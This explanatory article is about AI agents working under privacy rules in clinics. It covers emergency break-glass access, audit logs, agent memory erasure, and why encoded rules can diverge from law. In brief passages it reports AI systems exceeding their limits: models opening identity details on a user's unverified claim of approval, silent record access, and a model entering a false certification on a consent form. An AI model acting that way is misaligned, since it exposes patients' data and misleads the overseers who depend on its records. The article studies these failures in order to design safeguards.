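Suppose 1,000 patients have restricted records, and 30 of these records contain a fact that matters to the patient's care. If the gate keeps all the records closed, it makes 30 clinically harmful denials. If it opens them all, it needlessly exposes 970 patients' secrets. If missing a fact is 99 times as bad as opening a record needlessly, opening the records does less harm whenever more than 1% of them contain such a fact. In this example 3% do, so opening them would do less harm. A hard constraint would still keep them closed, because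 it treats the harm of opening a record needlessly as infinitely large.

However, L is difficult to estimate and includes harms beyond the embarrassment of one patient. If patients expect every doctor and agent to read everything, some will stop telling their doctors about drinking or depression, and those facts will be missing from every record. The law may also forbid the look-up regardless of the calculation's result.

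In a US primary care trial, 49% of the 105 patients chose to withhold some data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *When patients have control over health data, they restrict providers, study shows*. The trial's own report, *Provider Responses to Patients Controlling Access to their Electronic Health Records* (Tierney, Alpert and colleagues, 2015), found that 54% of the providers agreed that patients should have this control, while 71% felt that the quality of care would suffer. Yet the providers seldom used the override that would have shown them the hidden data.

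This could mean that the hidden data rarely mattered, or that the providers were busy, since Becker's Hospital Review reports that they viewed the records during only 48% of patient visits. The 71% reflects opinion about care rather than a measurement of it, so the trial does not show whether the restrictions harmed anyone.

In routine care, the agent can often avoid the conflict. Before raising the metformin dose, it can have a clinician ask the patient how much she drinks, as a careful doctor would anyway. Or a separate program could read the restricted record and return only a warning such as "do not raise this dose without a doctor". That program would still need permission to read the record, and the warning itself reveals some information. If the patient's kidney results allow the higher dose, a reader may guess the reason for the warning.

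### What the law requires in an emergency

An unconscious patient can't answer questions about her drinking or give consent. HIPAA's Security Rule therefore requires a clinic to establish emergency access procedures for obtaining necessary electronic PHI, and to implement them as needed (section 164.312(a)(2)(ii), reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (2020)).

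The section requires a procedure for emergency access, which doesn't have to be an override inside the agent's gate. If doctors can open the chart directly, the clinic may satisfy the rule even if its agent can never override the gate. But if the gate controls all access to the chart and has no emergency route, the clinic would probably break the Security Rule.

Certified record systems in the United States must also give "an identified set of users" access during an emergency, according to *Emergency access* (2024) from ONC, the federal health IT regulator. Since 2017 developers have only had to attest that their product does this, so a hospital should run its own test before relying on the function.

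Other rules contain emergency exceptions that an encoding could easily leave out:

- Under HIPAA, a clinic that has agreed to a patient's request to restrict her information may still use it if she needs emergency treatment and the information is necessary for that treatment.
- Under 42 CFR Part 2, an addiction programme may disclose records to medical staff in a genuine medical emergency if it can't obtain the patient's consent beforehand. The programme must document the disclosure.
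- Under the GDPR, Article 9(2)(c) allows the use of health data to protect somebody's vital interests if the patient is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Article 9(2)(h), the ordinary health care exception, will often apply too.

The American exceptions may soon grow. Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* (2026) reported that HHS intended its new Privacy Rule to allow more disclosures in emergencies and to increase the involvement of families and caregivers. A gate that requires recorded consent without exception would be stricter than any of these laws, especially when the patient is in greatest danger.

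### How hospitals use break-glass access

Hospitals usually handle emergencies with break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* describes the usual form, in which the user provides extra authentication and a specific reason before the chart opens. A member of the security or compliance staff tracks each access afterwards.

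A hospital can't list in advance every legitimate reason for opening a chart. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that care is too unpredictable for strict access rules and that in a crisis, making information available takes precedence over privacy. Overriding access restrictions, known as "breaking the glass", can also be useful outside emergencies. In *What's the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?*, a study of Swiss hospitals, a doctor describes doing this to advise on a patient in another department.

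The objection to an override is that staff may use it so often that the rule no longer restricts anything. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital's access logs and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of the users, had authorised themselves to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

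Overrides are much rarer in Australia's national system, My Health Record, where patients can set a code to restrict access. The Australian National Audit Office counted 205 emergency overrides in March 2019, up from 80 the previous July but only about 0.1% of all accesses. The rate was low mainly because patients had set a code on just 0.1% of records. Only 8.2% of the overrides opened a restricted record. In the rest, staff declared an emergency to open a record they could have opened normally.

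How often staff use an override therefore doesn't prove that they are snooping or that they understand the rule. In Norway, the ordinary permissions seem to have been too narrow for the way hospitals work. In Australia, many staff apparently didn't know what the override was for, and the auditors suggested more training.

Overrides can also weaken rules that protect patients' health. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of automated drug cabinets, describes nurses habitually using the override, sometimes because of queues. Each override skips the pharmacist's check for a wrong drug or dose. One remedy in the review is to ask for the clinical indication at each override, so the hospital can find and fix the causes.

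### Does anyone review the overrides?

Break-glass access replaces a check before the action with a review after it, so the rule has little effect if the review doesn't happen. The Australian agency that runs My Health Record asked organisations for a written explanation of every override. Some never replied, and some replies suggested a breach of the law. When the auditors reported, the agency had referred none of these cases to the privacy regulator.

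That regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), later surveyed 150 family doctors' clinics and 150 pharmacies that had all used the override in 2022, according to the system's logs. In OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, 65% of respondents were apparently unaware that anyone in their organisation had used it. Only 28% said they made a record each time they used it, and fewer than 13% reviewed the access logs. Even among the 89 organisations with a written policy on keeping such records, almost half didn't keep them.

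5% of respondents gave only unauthorised reasons for using the override, so the survey doesn't show widespread abuse. But organisations can't say whether an access was justified if they don't know about it.

Hixny, a New York exchange for health records, reviews all emergency access requests, according to its *User Audits*. A large hospital may have too many to review. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing their hospital's log for misuse was not feasible, because it was huge and many of the stated reasons were standard phrases or uninformative. In *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass’ Policies in Hospitals*, Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018) sorted more than 60,000 transactions at a university hospital into plausible and questionable ones, so that the hospital's data protection officer could examine the questionable ones instead of a random sample.

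Hospitals can also use the override log to improve the rule. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log pointed to needs that the hospital could meet without an exception. If doctors keep overriding the rule to advise colleagues in other departments, the hospital can give them ordinary access whenever a request for advice is recorded. The remaining overrides will then be fewer and easier to review.

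### Who may break the glass for an AI agent?

The hospital studies looked at human staff, so their results may not apply to agents. HIPAA doesn't rule out giving an agent emergency rights. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* lets a clinic grant access to "persons or software programs". The same section requires a unique identifier for each user, so an agent shouldn't use a doctor's login for emergency access.

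One argument against letting an agent invoke the override is that break-glass access relies on people fearing the consequences of misuse. A nurse who opens a neighbour's chart knows that she may be asked why and could lose her job, whereas an agent has no job to lose. An agent can also produce a convincing reason for any request, and three of the models that Lee and colleagues tested often opened identity details merely because a user claimed to have approval. An agent with its own override could therefore gain access on a false claim of urgency.

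The volume of requests matters too. Suppose a hospital's agents make 50,000 look-ups a day and break the glass in 0.1% of them, the Australian rate. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of the 50 cases needs about four hours a day. At a rate of 1%, review takes almost 42 hours of staff time a day, and the hospital will soon stop doing it properly.

On the other side, waiting for a person can be dangerous. If a patient collapses at three in the morning and the agent is preparing her medication list for the emergency team, a doctor may not have time to answer a prompt. The clinic could reduce the delay in several ways without giving the agent a general override:

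- The agent asks for emergency access, and any clinician treating the patient can approve it with one tap.
- If nobody answers within a minute or so, the gate releases a short list the clinic has chosen in advance, such as allergies and current drugs. It does this only if another system has recorded an emergency, for example through a resuscitation call.
- The access covers one patient, ends after a fixed time and alerts a named person immediately.

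The second option depends on a record that the agent didn't create and can't alter. It would still fail if the resuscitation call were for a different patient or if the list omitted something important, so a clinic should rehearse it with staff before using it. The agent also has to say clearly that it has seen only part of the patient's record, or the team may take an empty allergy list to mean the patient has no allergies.

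### When no action satisfies every rule

An agent can reach a point where every available action endangers the patient, breaks a privacy rule or leaves the task unfinished. In routine care, it should leave the task unfinished. If the metformin agent can't set a safe dose without the restricted record, it should hand the case to a clinician, as long as the patient can safely wait.

When waiting is dangerous, the clinic needs an order of priorities. One way to define it is to give each possible action three values. Let h be 1 if the action would leave the patient at risk of serious and imminent harm, and 0 otherwise. Let v be the number of restricted items the action exposes, and let r be its usefulness for the task. The agent should keep the actions with the lowest h, narrow those to the ones with the lowest v, and then choose the one with the highest r.

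Suppose an unconscious patient needs a drug that could interact with one listed in her restricted record, and the record contains 40 items:

| Action | h | v | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until she can consent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the drug without checking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Open only her list of current drugs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open the whole restricted record | 0 | 40 | 1 |

The order selects the third action. It also prevents the agent from using the emergency to justify unrelated actions. For example, sending the insurer a summary wouldn't lower h, so the emergency is no reason to relax the privacy rule and send one.

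Restricting h to serious and imminent harm is essential because almost any extra fact about a patient might reduce some risk slightly. If h measured every small risk, the agent would open everything. But a program can't reliably judge how serious or imminent a danger is in an unfamiliar case, so either a clinician has to make that judgement or the clinic has to define in advance a few events that count as emergencies.

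Where the law has an emergency exception, the encoded rule should include it. The clinician's declaration of an emergency then becomes part of the state, and opening the drug list breaks no constraint, so treatment can go ahead without loosening the gate. If the law has no exception for the case, a clinician who can answer for the decision should decide whether to break the law for the patient's sake. The gate should therefore keep blocking the agent but leave the clinician another way to reach the record.

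## What can an audit log prove?

A clinic can check emergency overrides, missed deadlines and matters of judgement only after the event, so it depends on its audit log, which is the trace in searchable form. Suppose a patient complains in March that the metformin agent looked up her telephone number in December. A good log can show whether the agent did so and which rule allowed it, but often can't show whether the look-up was lawful.

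### What the law asks a clinic to record

HIPAA's Security Rule requires a clinic to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic PHI (section 164.312(b), in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*). Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D), reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), also requires it to regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. Neither section lists the fields a log must contain. HHS's *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017) confirms that the clinic must decide what to collect and how often to review it, based on its own risk analysis. A log that recorded only "agent opened chart 4471" might therefore be acceptable, but it would be little help with the complaint.

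Under Section 164.316, the clinic must keep its security policies for six years, along with records of any action that the Security Rule requires it to document. The section doesn't expressly mention individual log entries, so a cautious clinic keeps those for six years too.

Patients can also ask for an "accounting", a list of certain disclosures of their PHI during the previous six years (Federal Register, 2011). It gives the date, recipient and purpose of each disclosure, with a brief description, according to d3rx's *HIPAA Accounting of Disclosures*. The text at Bricker Graydon excludes disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations. The metformin patient's list would therefore omit the message to the pharmacist and the summary to her insurer. It would also omit every look-up inside the clinic, because a look-up is a use and not a disclosure. A summary sent to the wrong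 insurer would have to appear, since no permission covers it.

The GDPR puts more weight on evidence. Article 5(2) requires the clinic to follow the data protection principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does, so a clinic that can't show why its agent opened a record has a legal problem even if the agent had a good reason. Article 30 requires a register of processing activities, with their purposes, the categories of data and the recipients. The register describes kinds of processing, such as "dose adjustment uses laboratory results", and doesn't list single look-ups, so the clinic also needs the log.

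The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them to keep the logs for at least six months. An agent that sets doses will usually be high-risk, because it is a medical device that needs outside certification. The duties were originally due to apply to such devices from August 2027, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed new dates: 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

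The European Health Data Space will give patients a right to see who opened their records through the new access services, when, and which data they saw, which is roughly what HIPAA's accounting leaves out. This information must stay available for at least three years after each access. The right starts in stages in March 2029 and March 2031. The regulation was written with healthcare providers and individuals in mind, so clinics will have to decide how to show a patient that a program opened the record.

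### One look-up, field by field

Suppose the agent opens the patient's kidney result at 10:42 on 3 December 2026. The gate writes an entry with the time, a sequence number and eight other fields:

| Field | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | dosing-agent-03, with its model version | Which software account made the request | Why the model chose this step |
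| Responsible person | Dr Silva | Whom the clinic had put in charge of the agent | Whether she was supervising it |
| Patient | Code 4471 | Whose record the agent asked for | Whether the record also describes her sister |
| Purpose | Dose review, order 8812 | That the agent cited an order somebody can look up | That the dose review needed this result |
| Rule version | Privacy rules, version 14 | Which rules the gate applied | That version 14 reads the law correctly |
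| Labels used | Laboratory result; no restriction | Which facts the gate relied on | That those facts were true |
| Decision | Permit | The gate's verdict | That the look-up was lawful |
| Override | None | That nobody used the gate's override | That nobody opened the chart by another route |

The version of the rules applied to a disclosure is easy to omit from a log and hard to reconstruct later. HHS's new permission for sharing with social services takes effect on 19 January 2027, so a reviewer who judged a December 2026 disclosure by the February 2027 rules could approve a disclosure that was unlawful when it was made.

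The entry also records only what the gate allowed, not what the record system sent back, which might have been one kidney result or ten years of them. The record system should write a second entry listing the items it returned, with the same sequence number so that a reviewer can match the two. These second entries are the only way to find the silent access that Lee and colleagues measured.

### Untampered, complete, accurate, sufficient

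A log is untampered if nobody has changed or removed an entry since the software wrote it. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text almost certainly gives a different code. Each entry e_n gets a code that also depends on the code before it:

h_n = H(h_{n−1}, e_n)

If somebody changes entry 2 from "permit" to "block", h_2 no longer matches, and neither does any later code. But an administrator who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and then recalculate every code after it. The clinic can limit this by sending the newest code to an outside party every hour, so that the administrator can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being caught.

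HHS warns that unprotected logs let hackers and malicious insiders cover their tracks. Stanford's *HIPAA Security* policy bans falsifying log files, restricts who can open them and separates the duties of security staff where possible. Measures like these and the hash chain protect existing entries but don't ensure that every event is logged.

A log is complete if it contains every relevant event. In *I v Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered an incomplete one. A nurse with HIV was a patient at the hospital where she worked, and she suspected that colleagues had read her file. The hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations, by department and not by person, and deleted them once the file went back to the archive. She lost in the Finnish courts because she couldn't prove that anyone had read her file improperly. The European court found that Finland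 had violated her right to respect for private life, because the hospital's system had failed to protect her records from unauthorised access.

A clinic can check whether a log is complete by comparing it with a log that another system writes. If the gate recorded 1,200 look-ups on Tuesday and the record system recorded 1,204, four look-ups bypassed the gate. The comparison won't reveal look-ups that both logs miss, such as those made in a copy of the database that analysts use.

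Accuracy means that the entries are true. A hash chain would preserve a false entry unchanged, such as the certification that Claude Opus 5 entered on a consent form in the case from Vasudevan and colleagues. Detecting false entries requires comparing the log with evidence the agent didn't create, for example by phoning a sample of patients and asking what they agreed to.

Even a log with all three of these properties may not be enough for a legal finding. It might prove that the agent opened the telephone number at 10:43, for order 8812, under version 14 of the rules. Under the GDPR, somebody still has to decide whether the number was necessary for the dose review, which can't be determined from the log.

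One accurate log entry is enough to show that a patient consented, but the clinic needs a complete log to show that she never withdrew her consent, because its evidence is the absence of an entry.

### Settling what the log can settle

Garg and colleagues designed their auditing method for incomplete logs. Each condition in a rule is true, false or unknown, and the 2011 paper gives four reasons why one may be unknown:

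- It is a judgement predicate, such as a suspicion of crime.
- It concerns the future.
- Another system holds the answer, as when the staff directory is separate from the message log.
- The log has gaps in its record of the past.

The method is a function, reduce(log, policy), which works as follows:

1. If the rule covers every event of some kind, such as every message, find the matching events in the log and make a copy of the rule for each. Keep the general rule for events the log doesn't yet contain.
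2. Look up each condition in the copies. Replace it with "true" or "false" if the log settles it, and leave it alone if it is unknown.
3. Simplify. "True and X" becomes X, "false and X" becomes false, "true or X" becomes true, and "false or X" becomes X.
4. Return whatever is left, called the residual policy. People settle the judgement predicates in it, and the rest waits until the log has grown. The next run starts from the residual policy.

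Step 1 solves the hardest technical problem, which is that a rule about "every message" covers infinitely many possible messages, so a program that tried them all would never finish. Garg and colleagues require each such rule to begin with a condition that only finitely many logged events can meet, such as "the clinic sent this message". Of HIPAA's 84 clauses on sending information, 81 fit this form directly. The other three fit if a person judges part of the clause as a single condition.

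The paper's own example concerns a request for records, and a simplified version shows how the method works. When a patient asks for her record, the records office must send her a message m within 30 days, and m must contain what she asked for. The second condition, contains(m), is a judgement predicate, because m may be free text that a program can't reliably interpret. Suppose she asks on day 3:

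| Day of audit | New information | Residual policy for this request |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | No reply so far | The office sends some m by day 33 AND contains(m) |
| 12 | The office sent message M on day 11 | contains(M) OR (the office sends another m by day 33 AND contains(m)) |
| 13 | A member of staff reads M and finds that the kidney results are missing | The office sends another m by day 33 AND contains(m) |
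| 34 | No other message | False, so the clinic has broken the rule |

If the staff member had found everything in M, contains(M) would have been true and the request would have been closed on day 13. The original example also requires the office to reply as soon as feasible, so the reviewer has to ask whether it could have replied on day 3 or day 7.

Garg and colleagues prove that each run finishes, that the residual policy contains only conditions the log left unknown, and that this policy always gives the same answer as the original one as the log grows. They also show that the first run after a violation will find it if the log is complete up to the present and the rule has no judgement predicates and doesn't depend on the future.

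The verdict on day 34 depends on the log being complete in this way. If the office could have posted a paper copy without logging it, the correct answer is "unknown", and a program that treated the missing entry as proof would wrongly report a violation by the clinic.

The proofs also assume that a condition never changes once the log has settled it, but hospitals correct their records. If the clinic discovers on day 20 that the sender of M had left the records office, it has to rerun the audit from the original rule, because the residual policy no longer contains the condition about the sender's role.

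The method also relies on unverified labels. In one of the paper's examples, it takes a message's contents and purpose from the sender's tags, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the content tags may be wrong. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues leave purpose to a human expert, which is safer but sends far more disclosures to reviewers.

Datta and colleagues also suggest running reduce before an action, on a copy of the log that includes the action as if it had already happened. The action complies with the encoded policy if the result is "true" and breaks it if the result is "false". Any other result is a list of conditions for somebody to check first. A gate built this way could permit, block or hold an action, and show the clinician exactly what to check. They think audits would still be needed, because purposes, beliefs and future duties are often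 unknown when the action takes place.

Their team implemented reduce and used it to check simulated logs against the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, by Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, presents a version that checks events as they arrive and keeps short summaries of the past where it can. This version ran up to 2.5 to 6.5 times faster than a method much like reduce on rules derived from HIPAA, again with simulated logs. In a hospital, human time is likely to be a tighter limit than computing time. Datta and colleagues therefore describe a second algorithm, which learns from earlier audits how to divide a fixed budget among the kinds of judgement people must make.

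### Finding improper access in hospital logs

Hospitals mostly use their logs to look for staff who read records out of curiosity. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre proposed a way to narrow the search. Their program checks the rest of the hospital's database for a reason behind each access. If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her chart. The program finds common patterns of this kind automatically and infers which staff work together, so the appointment can also explain why a nurse on Dr Dave's team opened the chart. On data from the University of Michigan Health System, it explained over 94% of accesses.

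At a hospital with a million accesses a week, the remaining 6% would be 60,000, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours. Many of these accesses will be innocent, but the database has no record of the reason for them, such as a doctor giving a colleague informal advice. A person's first access to a particular chart is the hardest to explain, because there is no earlier contact to point to. In a 2013 follow-up, Fabbri and LeFevre added information about which departments treat which diagnoses, and this doubled the number of first accesses they could explain.

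Another approach is to train a program on past investigations. Aziz Boxwala and colleagues (2011) asked privacy officers to label 1,291 accesses as suspicious or appropriate, trained two statistical models on them, then tested the models on 58 accesses that the hospital had separately investigated and found improper. The better model flagged 79% of the 58, and a simpler baseline method flagged none. This is a good result for a small test, but the hospital had already noticed all 58 cases, and violations that nobody noticed may look different.

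Neither method was designed for AI agents, and looking for a care relationship would probably work badly on them. The metformin agent opens a chart because there is an order for that patient, so the order would explain every look-up in the chart, even an unnecessary one such as her telephone number. An auditor therefore has to ask why the agent opened each item in the chart.

In other ways agents are easier to audit than people. An agent may do the same kind of task thousands of times, so if it opens contact details in 2% of dose reviews, a reviewer can start with that 2%. A clinic can also rerun an agent. If the agent repeats the task 20 times without the telephone number and gets the same dose each time, that is fairly strong evidence that it didn't need the number. Reruns supply some of the evidence on data minimisation that a single trace lacks, but only if the clinic has kept everything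 the agent read.

### Logs that contain patient data

A log detailed enough for a rerun is a medical record. It contains kidney test results, notes and messages, often from many patients, and its readers are usually engineers and security staff who aren't involved in the patients' care. HHS advises clinics to strictly limit access to audit trails, and someone also has to record who reads them.

A blocked action can be revealing too. The entry "blocked: addiction programme letter, patient 4471" discloses that such a letter exists.

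One compromise is to keep two logs. The long-term log, kept for six years, holds the fields in the table above and refers to a kidney result by its number and version. The second log holds the full text of what the agent read and wrote, and the clinic deletes it much sooner unless someone has complained or opened an investigation. After that, the clinic can no longer rerun old tasks. A patient who complains after two years can learn which items the agent opened, but perhaps not what it did with them.

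Hash chains make deletion harder, because removing a patient's name from an old entry changes that entry's hash and breaks the chain. The clinic can avoid this by writing a random code in the log instead of the patient's name and storing the list that matches codes to names elsewhere. When it has to erase the link between a patient and her code, it deletes her line from the list, and the chain stays intact. The remaining entries may still identify her if they mention a rare disease or a small village.

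### Erasing what an agent remembers

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or giving it up. They warn that a deleted record can survive in material the agent derived from it.

Suppose a patient leaves the blood sugar study and asks the clinic to erase the study's copy of her results, and no exception applies. After the clinic deletes the copy, the agent may still have a note that her blood sugar has risen since June, a weekly summary covering her and 39 other participants, and a search index built from both. It may also have saved her earlier consent, and could act on it later even though the consent register shows that she withdrew.

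To find all of this, the clinic needs each stored item to list its sources. It can then start from the deleted result, find every item that lists it as a source, then every item that lists those, and so on until nothing new turns up. It deletes the note and the index entries, and has the agent rewrite the summary from the other 39 participants' data. If the clinic has trained a model on the results, deleting files won't remove what the model learned.

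The log can prove that the clinic sent the deletion commands and that each store confirmed them. It can't prove that no copy remains, because the clinic sends no command for a copy that nobody listed. A clinic can test for such copies with traceable made-up values like the ones Lee and colleagues used. It creates a record for a fictitious patient with a distinctive test result, lets the agent work with the record for a month, deletes it and then searches every store for the value. If the value turns up, the deletion process has a fault. Even if it doesn't, the search may have missed a paraphrase such as "blood sugar unusually high".

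### When the software declares itself compliant

Reading logs is slow, so people may want an AI system to judge compliance instead. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for its own reports. One agent coordinates four others that estimate whether an insurer will refuse a claim and what might change the outcome. Fixed rules then remove identifiers from the report, and a language model reviews it using a summary of HIPAA and a GDPR checklist. In the paper's main example, the model labeled the report compliant with both laws.

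Pattern-matching scanners found 280 identifiers in the drafts of 100 reports and none in the released versions. Of these, 138 were insurers' names, 141 were claim numbers and one matched a pattern for patient information, so the test is weak evidence of how well the system removes people's names, addresses or identifying details in free text. The system also removes identifiers with the same kind of tool, so an identifier that fits no pattern could be missed by both the removal and the test.

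The reviewer model judged 98 of the 100 reports fully compliant. No lawyer or privacy officer assessed the same reports, so this result doesn't show how often the model was right. The claims were also synthetic, so no report could have violated a real patient's rights.

The passages the reviewer cites also don't always support its advice. It advised that a qualified person must make the final decision on a claim, and cited a passage from its HIPAA summary. That advice is sensible, but the passage, as printed in the paper, is about government investigations and permitted disclosures, and doesn't mention human review. Because the passage is real, a check that confirms only that cited passages exist would miss the mismatch.

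Most importantly, the reviewer checks only the report, not the organisation that produced it. The system sends its prompts to an outside company's servers, and Campos and colleagues note that real use would need suitable contracts and security arrangements. A clinic without them could break HIPAA with every prompt even if the reviewer approved every report. Campos and colleagues also state that the agent does not by itself establish legal compliance, but a reader who sees only ticks beside "HIPAA" and "GDPR" may not realise this.

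An automated reviewer would be more useful if it returned something like a residual policy. For the insurer's summary, it could report that the fields match the approved list, that the patient's consent covers the addiction programme's letter, and that nobody has yet confirmed that the hosting company has a contract. The clinic's privacy officer would then know what to check next.

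## Why can a system pass every check and still break the law?

A log in which every entry is "permit" proves formal satisfaction, which means that the trace meets the encoded rules. Compliance means meeting the law. A clinic can have either without the other. Each cell in this table describes where the clinic would stand if the action went ahead:

| | The clinic complies with the law | The clinic breaks the law |
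|---|---|---|
| The trace meets the encoded rules | The agent reads a kidney result for a dose review and messages the pharmacist | The agent sends the insurer exactly the approved fields, but the clinic has never analysed the risks to its electronic records |
| The trace breaks the encoded rules | In Ohio, the agent opens a patient's telephone number so that a nurse can ring her about the new dose. HIPAA allows this, but the clinic's own rule keeps contact details closed during dose reviews | The agent attaches a therapist's separate notes to the insurer's summary without the patient's authorisation |

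A working gate blocks both actions in the bottom row. Blocking the therapist's notes is what the clinic bought it for. Blocking the telephone number slows the nurse down and may mean the patient gets less care, but it breaks no privacy law. The top right cell is the dangerous one because the gate's log looks the same there as in the top left.

*Early Lessons Learned in the ENDORSE Project* (Olislaegers, 2012), a paper on compliance software, lists three requirements for a company. It must meet its legal obligations, its policies must be compatible with the law, and its handling of data must follow both. A gate checks the handling of data against the encoded policies, so it can't detect a fault in the policies themselves.

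### Laws outside the encoding

Earlier sections described formulas that misstate HIPAA or the GDPR. A formula that states one law accurately can also give the wrong answer if a second law applies.

Suppose a mother asks the clinic's agent for her 15-year-old daughter's record, which includes a prescription for contraception. HIPAA usually lets a parent act for a child, but generally not when state law lets the child consent to the care alone. A gate that encodes HIPAA correctly but has no table of state laws would send the whole record.

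Olislaegers gives a similar example from Europe, where software for data protection law must account for differences between countries in the age at which people stop being minors. Covering every relevant law is almost impossible, so Olislaegers advises developers to limit what their software covers and tell users what those limits are. A clinic could have the gate hold every request about a minor until a member of staff reviews it.

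Two laws may also conflict. Lawyers then apply rules of priority, under which higher law overrides lower, specific law overrides general, and newer law overrides older. Olislaegers prefers to give software these rules rather than a fixed ranking of laws, because a fixed ranking goes out of date when the law changes. But the rules of priority sometimes conflict too, for example when a new general law contradicts an old specific one, and the clinic then needs a lawyer to decide which law applies.

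### Words that need judgement

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why drafters can't avoid unclear cases. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers an electric toy car, because its drafters never thought about toy cars and so never decided whether children's pleasure matters more than quiet. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture", a term he borrowed from Friedrich Waismann.

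Olislaegers quotes Waismann's view that more accurate rules can fix vagueness but not open texture, which is the possibility that a clear word becomes unclear in a case nobody foresaw. For example, "goods" seemed to mean things people can touch, but the meaning became unclear when somebody stole electricity.

HIPAA's definition of psychotherapy notes, which depends on who recorded them and where they are kept, may have the same problem. Suppose a therapist uses an AI scribe, a program that transcribes the session, and the transcript stays on the scribe company's server. The therapist started the recording but didn't write the transcript, which is separate from the chart only because of how the company built its software. Lawyers might disagree about whether the transcript counts as psychotherapy notes or ordinary PHI, but the gate has to classify it as one or the other before the agent can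 send it to the insurer.

The words "necessary" and "reasonable" cause trouble more often, because drafters choose them for their flexibility. What counts as a reasonable effort to limit PHI depends partly on the tools a clinic can buy, so an encoded rule can become too lax even if the wording of the law stays the same. If gates become cheap and common, a regulator may decide that reasonable efforts include having one.

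Olislaegers argues that developers shouldn't hardcode open norms at all. Unless the highest court has ruled, no single reading prevails over the others. Legislators deliberately left the choice of reading to organisations, and software that makes the choice for them removes an opportunity for moral reasoning. The organisation also remains accountable for a reading it didn't choose and may not know about.

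The GDPR contains many such norms. Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, describe its usual approach as "yes, but". An organisation may process personal data, but only if it meets conditions that often require balancing competing interests. They build on a 2014 article by Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes, "Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded", which examined the draft GDPR and concluded that "privacy by design" should not mean making software enforce the rules. Koops and Leenes thought it might be more productive to foster the right mindset in the people who build and run the systems.

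Their title is too strong as a claim about every rule, since *Enforcing the GDPR* later enforced the withdrawal of consent and several other rights in working software. But the claim still holds for words like "necessary". A good language model may predict how most lawyers would apply such a word, but its prediction has no authority in a case that no court has decided.

### When the law changes overnight

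In April 2024 HHS added protections for reproductive health information to the Privacy Rule. If a requester such as the police or a court wanted PHI that might relate to reproductive health care, the clinic first had to get a signed attestation that the requester would not use it for a prohibited purpose. A gate can easily check for that document.

On 18 June 2025 a federal judge in Texas vacated most of the rule in *Purl v. HHS*, a case brought by a doctor. The ruling blocked enforcement nationwide, as the O'Neill Institute's *Purl's HIPAA ruling rolls back essential reproductive privacy protections nationwide* explains. The judge found that HHS had exceeded its authority, according to Reed Smith's *Federal Court vacates 2024 HIPAA Reproductive Health Privacy Rule* (2025). The attestation requirement had applied to clinics for less than six months. It ended immediately, and only a minor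 change to privacy notices survived, according to Wyrick Robbins' *U.S. District Court Vacates HIPAA Reproductive Health Privacy Rule Nationwide*.

A gate that still required attestations the next morning would have blocked disclosures that HIPAA allowed. Blocking them is usually lawful, because HIPAA seldom requires a disclosure. But suppose a court had ordered the clinic to hand over a patient's records by Friday, and the gate held them past that deadline because the other side had not signed a form that no longer had legal force. The clinic would have disobeyed the court even though the gate's trace met every encoded rule.

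New regulations usually give clinics more warning than court rulings do. The Privacy Rule that HHS issued in November 2026 came almost six years after the proposal (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*), and clinics have until July 2027 to comply. A court ruling can leave no time to prepare, so someone at the clinic needs the authority to switch off a single encoded rule on the day of the ruling.

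A court can also change what a label means. In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a dispute about pseudonymised data, where codes replace names but somebody keeps the key that links them. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte, and people complained that the Board hadn't told them it was sharing the data.

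The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) holds that coded data may be personal for the sender but not for a recipient that can't identify anybody. But the duty to inform people arises when the sender collects the data, so it depends on whether the sender can identify them. The case concerned a regulation that binds EU institutions, but it matters for clinics because the GDPR defines personal data identically, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out.

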